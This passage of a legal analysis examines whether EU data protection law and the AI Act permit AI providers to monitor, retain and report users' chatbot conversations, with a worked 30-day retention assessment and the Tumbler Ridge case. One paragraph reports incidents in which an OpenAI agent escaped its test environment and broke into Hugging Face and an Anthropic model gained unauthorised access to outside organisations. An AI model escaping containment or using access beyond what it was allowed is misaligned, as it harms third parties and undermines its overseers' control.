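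The opinion also gives providers an argument for monitoring. It lists malicious use of AI among the risks to people's security, and suggests that authorities consider whether a company has controls against uses such as phishing, fraud and deepfakes. Monitoring is one such control, so a provider that did none would find it harder to defend the rest of its service. However, the opinion doesn't recommend keeping logs.

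Much then depends on what users can reasonably expect. In the Meta case, the Court found that users couldn't reasonably expect Facebook to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service was free. It also doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing. A privacy policy helps, but the EDPB does not accept that people expect something merely because a company disclosed it. Most chatbot users probably expect an automatic check for abuse, much as they expect a spam filter. Far fewer would expect a stranger to read the conversation, and the clerk in Lyon has no expectations of the provider.

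A company can strengthen its case in the balancing test with safeguards, which the opinion calls mitigating measures, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires. Article 32 already requires suitable security, so restricting access to the log or recording who opens it adds little. Publishing the balancing test or deleting data earlier than the law requires would help more. The opinion also suggests an unconditional right to opt out, but that would defeat misuse monitoring because people who misuse the model would opt out.

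### A worked assessment of 30-day retention

Suppose a provider keeps every prompt and answer for 30 days when customers use a model as capable as Claude Mythos. Staff can open a conversation only if a classifier has flagged it, and the provider doesn't use the log for training or product development. This design resembles the rule Anthropic introduced in June 2026, but the legal assessment would be similar for any company.

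A company could describe its interest as "detecting people who use the model to break into computer systems or develop biological weapons, when no single request reveals the attempt", whereas "keeping AI safe" would be too vague. For cyberattacks, the interest is clearly real and present, since Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using its less capable models for them. There is less evidence for biological weapons, since Anthropic's rescan of its contractors' conversations found no sign of concerning misuse. But in the Romanian case, the Court didn't require harm to have already happened, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people. The interest should pass for both cyberattacks and biological weapons.

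Necessity is much harder. The provider would have to explain why each less intrusive design is not enough.

| Less intrusive design | The provider's best argument against it | Weakness in that argument |
|---|---|---|
| Score each prompt live and store nothing | Misses attacks split into harmless-looking requests | A running count could reveal some of them |
| Store only a count of flags per account | Reviewers can't check a flag or rescan old text with a better classifier | The provider could store text once the count reaches a threshold |
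| Store text only for flagged conversations | A successful jailbreak may not trigger a flag | Failed attempts around it often will |
| Store all text for seven days | Misses slower campaigns, such as one that used a stolen key for about three weeks | Seven days would still have captured part of that campaign |
| Leave the log with the customer | The customer may be the attacker | Most large customers are not, and the provider could reserve its own logs for unknown ones |

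The designs differ in how much they collect. With a million users who each send ten prompts a day, the 30-day log would contain 300 million prompts at any moment, and a seven-day log would contain 70 million. Keeping only flagged conversations for 30 days would leave 15 million prompts if these conversations made up 5% of the traffic. The full 30-day log would therefore include 285 million prompts that no classifier had found suspicious, so the provider needs to know what it gains from storing them.

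No company has published that information. Anthropic has caught attacks by linking many requests, but that doesn't always require keeping their full text, or keeping it for 30 days. Since some customers already have zero data retention, a data protection authority would probably ask why the provider must keep everyone else's prompts.

The provider can fairly argue that it needs a full log to measure what a smaller one would miss, but that justifies a trial better than a permanent rule. It could keep everything for, say, three months, run the less intrusive designs on the same traffic, and count the attacks each one missed. If the full log caught many more, the provider would have the evidence it now lacks.

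If the provider can show necessity, the balance of interests is close. Business traffic to such a model contains a lot of source code, which is usually less private than a consumer's questions about a divorce, though it can still include names, passwords and customer records. The provider can also use its contracts to tell business users clearly what to expect. The restriction on opening unflagged conversations limits the intrusion for nearly everyone, and the attacks the provider hopes to stop could do severe damage. But the log is very large, many of the people in it are not customers, and someone might steal it or a court might demand it.

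On these facts, a provider could justify retaining text for 30 days when businesses use its most capable models, but only if it has internal evidence that it needs the text. The provider has to prove that it complies, so missing evidence counts against it, and an authority could reasonably find that the published evidence alone fails to show necessity.

Several facts could change the result:

| If it turned out that... | The likely result |
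|---|---|
| Counts of flags catch almost as many attacks as the full text | The log fails on necessity |
| Investigators rarely open text more than a week old | 30 days fails, but a week could pass |
| Several serious attacks came to light only through unflagged text that was weeks old | The case for 30 days becomes much stronger |
| The model gives attackers little that they couldn't get from an older one | The benefit is too small to justify storing everything |
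| The company also uses the log to improve its products | The balance probably turns against it |
| Staff can browse conversations without a flag | The balance probably turns against it |
| Many users are children, or use the model to discuss their health | The company needs stronger safeguards, and may fail anyway |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission would check such an assessment for most of these companies. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how it supervised AI products between 2021 and 2025. The regulator defines a legitimate interests assessment by the same three conditions and singles out children's rights as deserving particular attention. The report's observations on AI discuss legal basis at greater length than any other topic and treat data minimisation separately.

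According to the report, public decisions on these questions are scarce because much of the regulator's work with AI companies takes place through voluntary engagement before a product launches, separately from its formal inquiries. This gives the regulator a chance to change a monitoring system before it collects anyone's data, but outsiders may never learn what a company claimed was necessary or whether the regulator believed it.

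### Would the proposed Article 88bis change the answer?

The EU may soon state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as a new Article 88c, part of a package of changes to the EU's digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm CMS, the proposed article includes safeguards such as data minimisation, transparency and a right to object.

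By April 2026 the member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, had explicitly opposed the clause, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They did so although the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had both supported the idea if it came with safeguards, as Agence Europe reported. A June compromise still left the clause out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In September, Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, brought it back as Article 88bis, and on 21 October the governments approved it as part of their negotiating position (ST-14756-2026).

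*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the approved article as allowing companies to process personal data when developing and operating an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). The balancing test still applies because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the existing right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whichever lawful basis a company uses.

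The debate has mostly been about training, but the word "operating" could well cover misuse monitoring. Providers scan prompts as part of running a model, and the classifiers they use are themselves AI systems. Storing prompts and having people review them are further from the ordinary meaning of operating a system. A company could argue that it needs both to operate a dangerous model responsibly, while a critic could reply that a model can answer questions without anyone reading them later. None of the published accounts of the article mentions misuse monitoring, so a court might eventually have to decide.

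If Cornelißen's reading is right, the article would do little to justify monitoring even if it does apply. It would confirm that the company has an interest worth considering, which is already the easiest condition to meet. The company would still have to show that it needs a 30-day log and that users' rights don't outweigh the benefit. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal commentary from June, made the same point about the Commission's version: companies can already rely on legitimate interests for AI, and each case still depends on the data, the purpose and the risks.

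Privacy campaigners expect a much bigger effect. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the approved text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb says companies would automatically be assumed to have an overriding interest whenever they train or use AI, even for data that people entered decades ago. It also argues that the references to safeguards and the right to object add nothing because those duties already apply. On this reading, a provider could presume that its log of every conversation was lawful, and a user would have to show otherwise.

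That goes further than the article as Cornelißen describes it, because the article keeps the balancing test and a company could still fail that test. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement on the September draft from ETUCE, a federation of European teachers' unions, makes a more moderate objection that is harder to dismiss. It warns that recognising AI as a legitimate interest could create a presumption that such processing is valuable to society. An authority would still weigh both sides, but the presumption would favour the company.

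Supporters present the change as a simplification. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister quoted in White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, said the package would lower compliance costs and help competitiveness and innovation. The law firm Osborne Clarke welcomed the Commission's proposal for offering more legal certainty without fundamentally changing policy. Certainty would help a safety team that now has to guess how 30 national authorities might interpret "necessary", but the proposed article seems to leave that word unchanged.

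Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' overall position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), although noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reported that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, who would be among those applying the new rules, opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent.

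Providers can't rely on Article 88bis yet because it isn't law. The European Parliament had no position as of 25 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Earlier that month, its political camps were still far apart (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can it negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission, and any of the wording could still change.

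## Does the EU AI Act require monitoring, and does that make it lawful?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to reduce the risk of serious misuse of their most capable models, which is hard to do without some monitoring. But the Act doesn't explicitly require them to keep users' conversations, so keeping them probably isn't a "legal obligation" under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR.

If a company could rely on a legal obligation, it wouldn't have to pass the balancing test. Users would also lose the right to object, because Article 21 of the GDPR doesn't cover processing based on a legal obligation.

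### What Article 55 requires

The Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision published by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists four duties. Providers must:

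- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level";
- "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

Article 55 doesn't mention prompts, logs or the monitoring of users. Its most relevant duty is the duty to mitigate risks, because this covers risks from a model's use as well as its development. A company that sold a model that could help build a biological weapon, and never checked what customers did with it, would struggle to show that it had mitigated the risk. But a company could do a lot to mitigate the risk without keeping text, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, selling only to vetted customers, or running live classifiers that store nothing.

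Much ordinary misuse also falls outside Article 55. The Lyon prompt might be part of a fraud, but people committed invoice fraud long before advanced AI existed. Even if the Article justified keeping logs to detect weapons work, a company would need another justification for using them to catch small-scale fraud.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

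### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in more detail how a company can comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A company that doesn't sign can use "alternative adequate means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

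Under Measure 3.5, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories "will conduct appropriate post-market monitoring" to learn about a model's capabilities and effects after its release. They must take into account eleven example methods, most of which involve no private conversations. For example, a company could search public forums for signs of misuse or pay people to report flaws.

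Two of the examples come closer to misuse monitoring: "implementing privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis techniques of the model's inputs and outputs", and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. Neither mentions logging by user, keeping full text or any retention period. The logging example also refers to watermarks and other ways of tracing where content came from, which is a different task from linking one person's requests. A company that cited this example to defend logging everyone's conversations would have to explain how its logging preserved privacy.

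Measure 5.1 gives "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" as an example of a safety mitigation. A live classifier that doesn't store prompts would fit. However, the company's mitigations must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaking. That requirement is more helpful to Anthropic, which gave best-of-N jailbreaking as a reason for its 30-day log. If live classifiers can't stop such attacks, a company might need more than live classifiers to meet the standard.

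The Code's rules on serious incidents provide the best argument for keeping text. A signatory must send an initial report within a set number of days after learning that its model was involved:

| Type of harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

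A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and "the inputs used". The company must then keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years.

If someone used a model to shut down a water company on 1 June and the police told the provider on 20 June, a 30-day log would still contain the attacker's prompts, but a seven-day log would not. The chapter's last recital says that information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company hears of an incident, and that companies are therefore justified in tracking relevant information beforehand.

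Still, a provider that had deleted the prompts wouldn't necessarily breach the Code. Signatories report "to the best of their knowledge" and must record what information they don't yet have. They can also redact a report where other EU law requires it, and the five-year retention period is also subject to EU law. If a data protection authority ordered a company to delete its logs after a week, the company could probably obey and still follow the Code.

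### Do these duties amount to a legal obligation?

Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, the EU or national law that creates a legal obligation must determine the purpose of the processing, serve the public interest and be proportionate to its aim. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, said that the law must be clear about what processing it requires and must not leave the company too much discretion over how to comply. It was interpreting the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the legal obligation basis has barely changed since.

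Banks can easily meet that standard when they check their customers' identities, because EU anti-money-laundering law requires the checks and requires banks to keep the records for five years. An AI company would have to argue from the much more general wording of Article 55. It could argue that the article is binding, that preventing attacks is in the public interest, and that nobody can mitigate misuse without looking for it. It could also cite Recital 45 of the GDPR, under which one law can be the basis for several processing operations.

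That argument gives some support to monitoring in general, but much less to storing everyone's text for 30 days. Article 55 lets the company choose its methods. The Code mentions logging, but only as an example, and the Code isn't law. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer some customers zero data retention (ZDR) on frontier models, which would break the law if Article 55 required providers to store text.

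Signing the Code doesn't turn its measures into legal obligations either, although it can make a company's choices harder to reverse. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must describe their safety measures in a report to the AI Office. A company that had justified a release by pointing to its 30-day log couldn't quietly stop keeping the log. But the company chose that safeguard itself, and if such a promise counted as a legal obligation, companies could avoid the GDPR's balancing test by promising the AI Office that they would collect more data.

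The AI Act also leaves the GDPR in force. Under Article 2(7), data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process in connection with their duties under the Act, with narrow exceptions that do not cover misuse logs. According to Recital 63, in a passage about high-risk systems, the Act provides a legal ground for processing personal data only where it specifically provides for one. Article 55 contains no such provision.

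Legal obligation fits much better as a basis once a company knows about a serious incident. Article 55 then requires the company to document and report what happened, so it could put the water company attacker's prompts in an incident file on this basis. It couldn't use the same basis to keep a million unrelated users' prompts in case one of them turned out to be an attacker.

### The Act's explicit rules on logs

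The AI Act's explicit log-keeping rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

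Lawmakers didn't write a similar rule for general-purpose models. That makes it harder to argue that Article 55 implies a duty to keep logs, though it isn't conclusive, since they may have wanted to leave room for new safety methods.

These rules aren't yet in force for such systems. *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the European Parliament approved amendments in June 2026 that delayed parts of the Act. From 2 December 2027, certain users of high-risk systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The log-keeping duties for hiring and credit systems start on the same day.

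A chatbot doesn't become a high-risk system just because its model is powerful. If a software company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of Claude, the log-keeping duties fall mainly on that company and the employers who use its tool, rather than on Anthropic. The logs would also serve a different purpose, letting people trace how the system worked and spot problems. Article 12 doesn't require them to contain every word.

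| What the company does | Relevant rule | Is it a legal obligation under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Scans prompts live | General duty to mitigate risk | Doubtful, because the company chooses the method |
| Keeps everyone's text for 30 days | No explicit rule; the Code mentions only "privacy-preserving logging" | Probably not |
| Keeps prompts connected to a known serious incident | Duty to document incidents | Probably, for the relevant data |
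| Reports a serious incident to the AI Office | Duty to report incidents | Yes, for the information the report needs |
| Keeps a high-risk system's event logs | Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Yes, once the duties apply |

### How the Act can still help a company

Even if Article 55 isn't a lawful basis, it strengthens a company's case for relying on legitimate interests. The company can argue that preventing large-scale cyberattacks is more than a private business aim, because EU law requires it to reduce that risk. The duty also makes users more likely to expect some monitoring, although few will have read the AI Act.

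The Code gives providers less help in showing that monitoring is necessary. Under the Code, measures should be proportionate to the risk, and it encourages targeted methods that reduce danger without taking away useful capabilities. It also often sets the "state of the art" as the minimum standard. A provider might argue that this means logging everything if its competitors do. But if OpenAI can detect the same attacks without giving its staff access to the text, as it claims, a data protection authority could treat that as the state of the art instead.

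The AI Act therefore makes it very unlikely that an authority could reasonably order a frontier company to stop monitoring altogether. An order to keep less text, or keep it for less time, would be much easier to reconcile with both laws.

### Guidance from the EDPB and the Commission

The EDPB and the Commission may settle some of this in joint guidelines. The EDPB announced in *109th Plenary meeting* that it was working with the AI Office on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. In March, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the guidelines would include practical examples and that a draft would go to public consultation in the coming months. In June the draft was still forthcoming, and IAPP thought the final version could arrive by the end of the year.

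The guidelines would help safety teams most by clarifying whether Article 55 can ever count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, and for which data. They could also define "privacy-preserving logging". The Code requires signatories to read its safety chapter in line with AI Office guidance, so a definition in the guidelines could influence both what the AI Office expects and what data protection authorities allow.

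### What the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has asked leading AI companies how they monitor the use of their models, but there is no public finding that OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitoring was inadequate. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a speech on 14 October 2026 in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the AI Office had sent requests for information on subjects including security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". She didn't name the companies.

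dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission wanted information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies. In one incident, in the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office sent its requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. That finding concerns what the companies disclosed and doesn't establish that they monitored too little.

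A request for information also comes well before any penalty. On 1 September, the Commission announced requests to more than 30 AI companies, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. A fine would require separate proceedings, in which the company could respond to preliminary findings. The rules for these proceedings took effect on 10 August and are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

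By November the Commission had asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question seems to be mainly about whether people can follow what a model is doing, which is a different problem from detecting criminals among its users. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists the same issue, alongside loss of control, among the subjects of a special expert meeting on 9 October.

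The AI Act may not cover the two incidents. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that its research exemption applies to testing. In any case, the incidents involved the companies' own agents, and records of those agents' actions should contain much less personal data than customers' conversations. The GDPR is therefore unlikely to have prevented either company from monitoring its agents more closely.

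## What extra limits apply when a conversation is sensitive or suggests a crime?

Legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing two kinds of personal data. Article 9 of the GDPR bars companies from processing special category data, such as data about someone's health, politics, religion or sex life, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Article 10 lets them process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. Both articles affect misuse monitoring, Article 9 because of what people tell chatbots and Article 10 because of what safety teams record about those people.

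### Sensitive data in ordinary chats

People ask chatbots about rashes, asylum claims and how to tell their parents they are gay. A provider can't remove these passages before scanning, because it would have to scan the text to find them. So it processes special category data as soon as the live classifier runs, even if it stores nothing.

The Court of Justice has interpreted the category of sensitive data very broadly. Its *OT* ruling (C-184/20, August 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, explains that people who received public funds had to declare their interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and that the declarations were published online. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can show whether someone is gay. The Court held that Article 9 covers data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information",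 as quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the customers were only probably buying for themselves. By the same reasoning, a question to a chatbot about insulin doses would probably count as health data, and a request for halal restaurants near a hotel might count as data revealing religious belief. Taken literally, the test could cover most of what people type, and the Court hasn't said what its limits are.

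Monitoring also produces sensitive data. A flag for suicidal intent is an inference about the user's health, and a flag for extremism may be an inference about political opinions. A provider that deletes the conversation but keeps the score, as Anthropic's retention periods allow, may be keeping the most sensitive part.

The Cologne Regional Court held on 17 September 2026 that Article 9 applies whether or not a company intends to collect sensitive information, according to de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), a post on a German data protection blog. Germany's consumer federation had sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over My AI, the app's ChatGPT-based chatbot. Snap used what people typed to decide which adverts to show them. It argued that it had advised users against sharing sensitive information, so anyone who did so had forced the data on it. The court rejected that defence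 and pointed out that the chatbot invited people to ask all sorts of questions, and that most users would never see advice on a separate privacy page.

Article 9 applies according to the type of data, so a good purpose helps a company only if it fits one of the exceptions. That includes looking for criminals, even though it is much easier to defend than showing adverts to users as young as 13. The court also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together, it can't rely on Article 6 instead. The Court of Justice had said much the same in the Meta case about data that a company collects in bulk and can't separate. On that view, a few medical questions could bring a whole safety log under Article 9.

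Providers have a decent counterargument from *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about Google's search engine. The Court accepted that Articles 9 and 10 apply to search engines, but only within the limits of their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, Google had to consider those articles when someone asked it to remove a link. A stricter reading would have made search engines illegal, and an AI company can argue that it would make chatbots illegal too. The comparison is imperfect because a search engine indexes what others have already published, while a chatbot provider invites private conversations and stores them.

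The Court was stricter in *Russmedia* (December 2025), where it required the operator of an online marketplace to identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them. The ruling makes it harder for companies to claim that they cannot sort sensitive data from other data. But it also lets providers argue that they must be allowed to process some sensitive data, because they cannot look for it without processing it.

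### Which exception could cover monitoring?

Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. The exceptions that come closest to covering misuse monitoring all have problems:

| Exception | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Fails for the same reasons as ordinary consent under Article 6 |
| Vital interests | Applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting |
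| Data the person has manifestly made public | A private chat isn't public |
| Legal claims | Covers evidence for a dispute, but hardly the scanning of everyone |
| Substantial public interest | Needs a proportionate EU or national law with safeguards |

The most promising exception is substantial public interest, and the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 contains a version that a safety team could use. It lets organisations process special category data where this is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts, asking for consent would defeat the purpose, and there is a substantial public interest.

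Ireland, where most of these companies have their EU controller, has no provision as direct. Section 41 of its own 2018 Act allows companies to reuse personal data, including special category data, where necessary and proportionate to prevent or detect crime. A provider could cite it to justify pulling one suspicious conversation from a user's chat history. It is a much weaker basis for scanning every conversation from the start, because it covers using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for.

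The AI Act doesn't authorise the use of sensitive data to monitor for misuse either. It expressly permits some use of such data to detect bias in AI systems, so its drafters could have included a similar permission in Article 55, but they didn't.

On a strict reading, EU law has no clear exception for scanning everyone's chats. Email providers have the same problem, but they have scanned messages containing health information for spam and viruses for decades, and regulators haven't tried to stop them. An authority would probably look for a way to tolerate a brief automated scan of chats too, but it would have less reason to tolerate a log that keeps health information for 30 days.

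### Would the pending amendment help?

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR includes an exception that would let companies process "residual" special category data when developing and operating AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. These are sensitive data that remain despite efforts to keep them out. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (2026) welcomed the aim but asked lawmakers to clarify how far the exception goes. According to Osborne Clarke, they thought it shouldn't apply where sensitive data are at the core of developing or operating the system. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected to any such exception for AI because the GDPR is supposed to treat all technologies alike.

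The governments' October 2026 position is narrower. According to Cornelißen's summary, sensitive data may be present in training data only incidentally, and a company that finds them must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

This could help a company that trains a misuse classifier on old conversations. It would do little for live monitoring, even if the final text covers operation as well as training. The clerk's mention of a medical operation in the Lyon prompt is incidental to a search for fraud. But a classifier for suicidal intent is designed to detect health data, and a duty to delete whatever it finds would defeat its purpose.

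### Is a flag data about a crime?

Suppose a provider records the flag "attempted malware development" on an account. If that flag is data relating to an offence, Article 10 applies, and the provider needs a law that authorises the record.

The Court has read Article 10 broadly. In *GC and Others*, it held that the article covers information about a criminal investigation or trial even if the person is never convicted. In a 2021 case about Latvia, which let anyone obtain information on drivers' penalty points, it held that Article 10 covers the points even though Latvian law classed the offences as administrative. The Court relied on the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, and it was worried about the stigma such data can bring.

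A flag can bring stigma too. A security consultant could lose an account and then a job over an accusation from a company that offers none of the protections of a trial. Article 10 also refers to "offences" separately from "convictions", so it can apply to someone who hasn't been found guilty.

But in both cases the suspicion or penalty came from the state. A flag records one company's view that someone may have broken its terms of use, and many things break those terms without being crimes. For example, EU law requires countries to criminalise producing hacking tools only when the producer lacks authorisation and intends the tools for an attack. Antivirus researchers write malicious code to test their products, and a classifier's score for a piece of code doesn't show whether its author intended an attack.

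The Dutch Supreme Court dealt with private suspicions in 2009, in a case about financial companies that recorded suspected fraudsters. It required facts firm enough to support more than a reasonable suspicion of guilt before a company could record someone in this way. A classifier score would fall well short of that. There doesn't seem to be a European ruling on AI flags, but the most sensible reading is that Article 10 starts to apply as the record becomes more specific:

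| Record | Does Article 10 apply? |
|---|---|
| A score of 0.8 for "malware" | Probably not, because it expresses no view on intent |
| A reviewer's note that the user is writing ransomware to extort money from a hospital | Probably |
| A ban for "violating our usage policies", linked to that note | Probably, because the note supplies the accusation |
| A file prepared for the police | Almost certainly |

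Giving a flag a bland name wouldn't change the answer if the records behind it describe a crime. Human review makes a flag more accurate and fairer to the user, but on this reading it also makes the record more likely to need special authorisation.

Whether the provider has that authorisation depends on national law:

| Country | When a company may process data about offences | Effect on monitoring |
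|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Among other cases, where necessary to prevent injury to a person, or loss of or damage to property | Covers most serious misuse |
| Netherlands | Mainly to protect itself or its staff against offences | Covers the theft of an API key, but not clearly a customer's attack on a hospital |
| France | Only listed bodies and purposes, including victims preparing legal action | Similar to the Netherlands |
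| Britain | Where necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts | Covers most serious misuse |

The GDPR doesn't make clear whether French or Irish law applies when the user is in France and the controller is in Dublin. If Irish law applies, Article 10 is a manageable obstacle for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If a French court applied French law, a provider would have trouble showing that it was the victim of the Lyon woman's fake invoice.

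### May a provider tell the police?

A company may usually report a particular case to the police, because Recital 50 of the GDPR supports such reports. The recital also covers several cases connected with the same crime or threat, so a company could hand over the records of five accounts used to attack the same hospital. It couldn't use the recital to send the police a daily list of everyone its classifier had flagged, and the Meta ruling on collecting data for law enforcement supports the same conclusion. Binding duties of secrecy override the recital, which matters when the customer is a law firm or a clinic.

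National law often provides a firmer legal basis. Section 41 of the Irish Act is well suited to a single report. In Germany, section 24 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets companies reuse data to avert a danger to public security or to prosecute crimes, unless the person's interests outweigh those purposes. German law can also require a report. Section 138 of the criminal code makes it a crime to credibly learn of a planned murder while it can still be prevented and not warn the authorities or the intended victim.

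In an emergency, Article 6 lets a provider process ordinary data to protect anyone's life, but the vital interests exception for health data applies only if the person the data are about is incapable of consenting. The exception would cover a user who has taken an overdose and stopped replying, but not someone planning a shooting, who is able to consent but unwilling to. If that person's conversation also discusses their psychiatric treatment, the provider needs another exception for that part, such as substantial public interest under a national law.

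The EU's Digital Services Act could provide both the permission and a duty to report. Its Article 18 requires a hosting service to promptly tell the police or courts if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. Where this duty applies, the company has a legal obligation as its basis for processing the data under Article 6 of the GDPR, and it can cite the Act as the EU law authorising the processing under Article 10.

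It is unclear whether a chatbot is a hosting service, which the Act defines as one that stores information provided by users at their request. A consumer's saved chats and uploaded files fit that description fairly well, but the model's answers don't, because the user didn't provide them. Temporary chats that a provider keeps for 30 days for its own safety purposes don't fit either, since the user asked it not to save them. So the Article 18 duty to report a planned murder might depend on whether the user had turned off the chat history. Regulating ChatGPT's search feature as a search engine wouldn't settle whether the duty applies to chats, because Article 18 covers only hosting.

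Article 18 doesn't require anyone to look for crimes, and Recital 56 of the Act rules out using the article as a legal basis for profiling users to find them. The duty begins when the company becomes aware of something suspicious. A human reviewer's conclusion probably counts as awareness, but an automated flag that nobody has read probably doesn't.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to report a ChatGPT user in Canada whose account its systems had flagged for possible violent activity. It banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).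 *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that about 25 other people were injured.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the user's account went to human review after the automated flag. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. They "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral at the time.

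The monitoring worked in that it found the account eight months before the attack, but the decision about what to do next failed, and perhaps the ban did too. After the police named the killer, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite its system for catching banned users who return.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria. It had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago", and the new criteria allow for users who may be dangerous even if they never mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under these criteria if it found the account today. She didn't say whether OpenAI had reviewed old bans after the criteria changed. OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on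 its automated systems' thresholds.

Outsiders can't judge how alarming the shooter's messages were. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, Weichel (2026) reported that British Columbia had sued OpenAI in California and that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, accused the company of withholding the chats. The province's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses and whether those responses could have influenced behaviour. The commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court.

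### How EU law would treat the same facts

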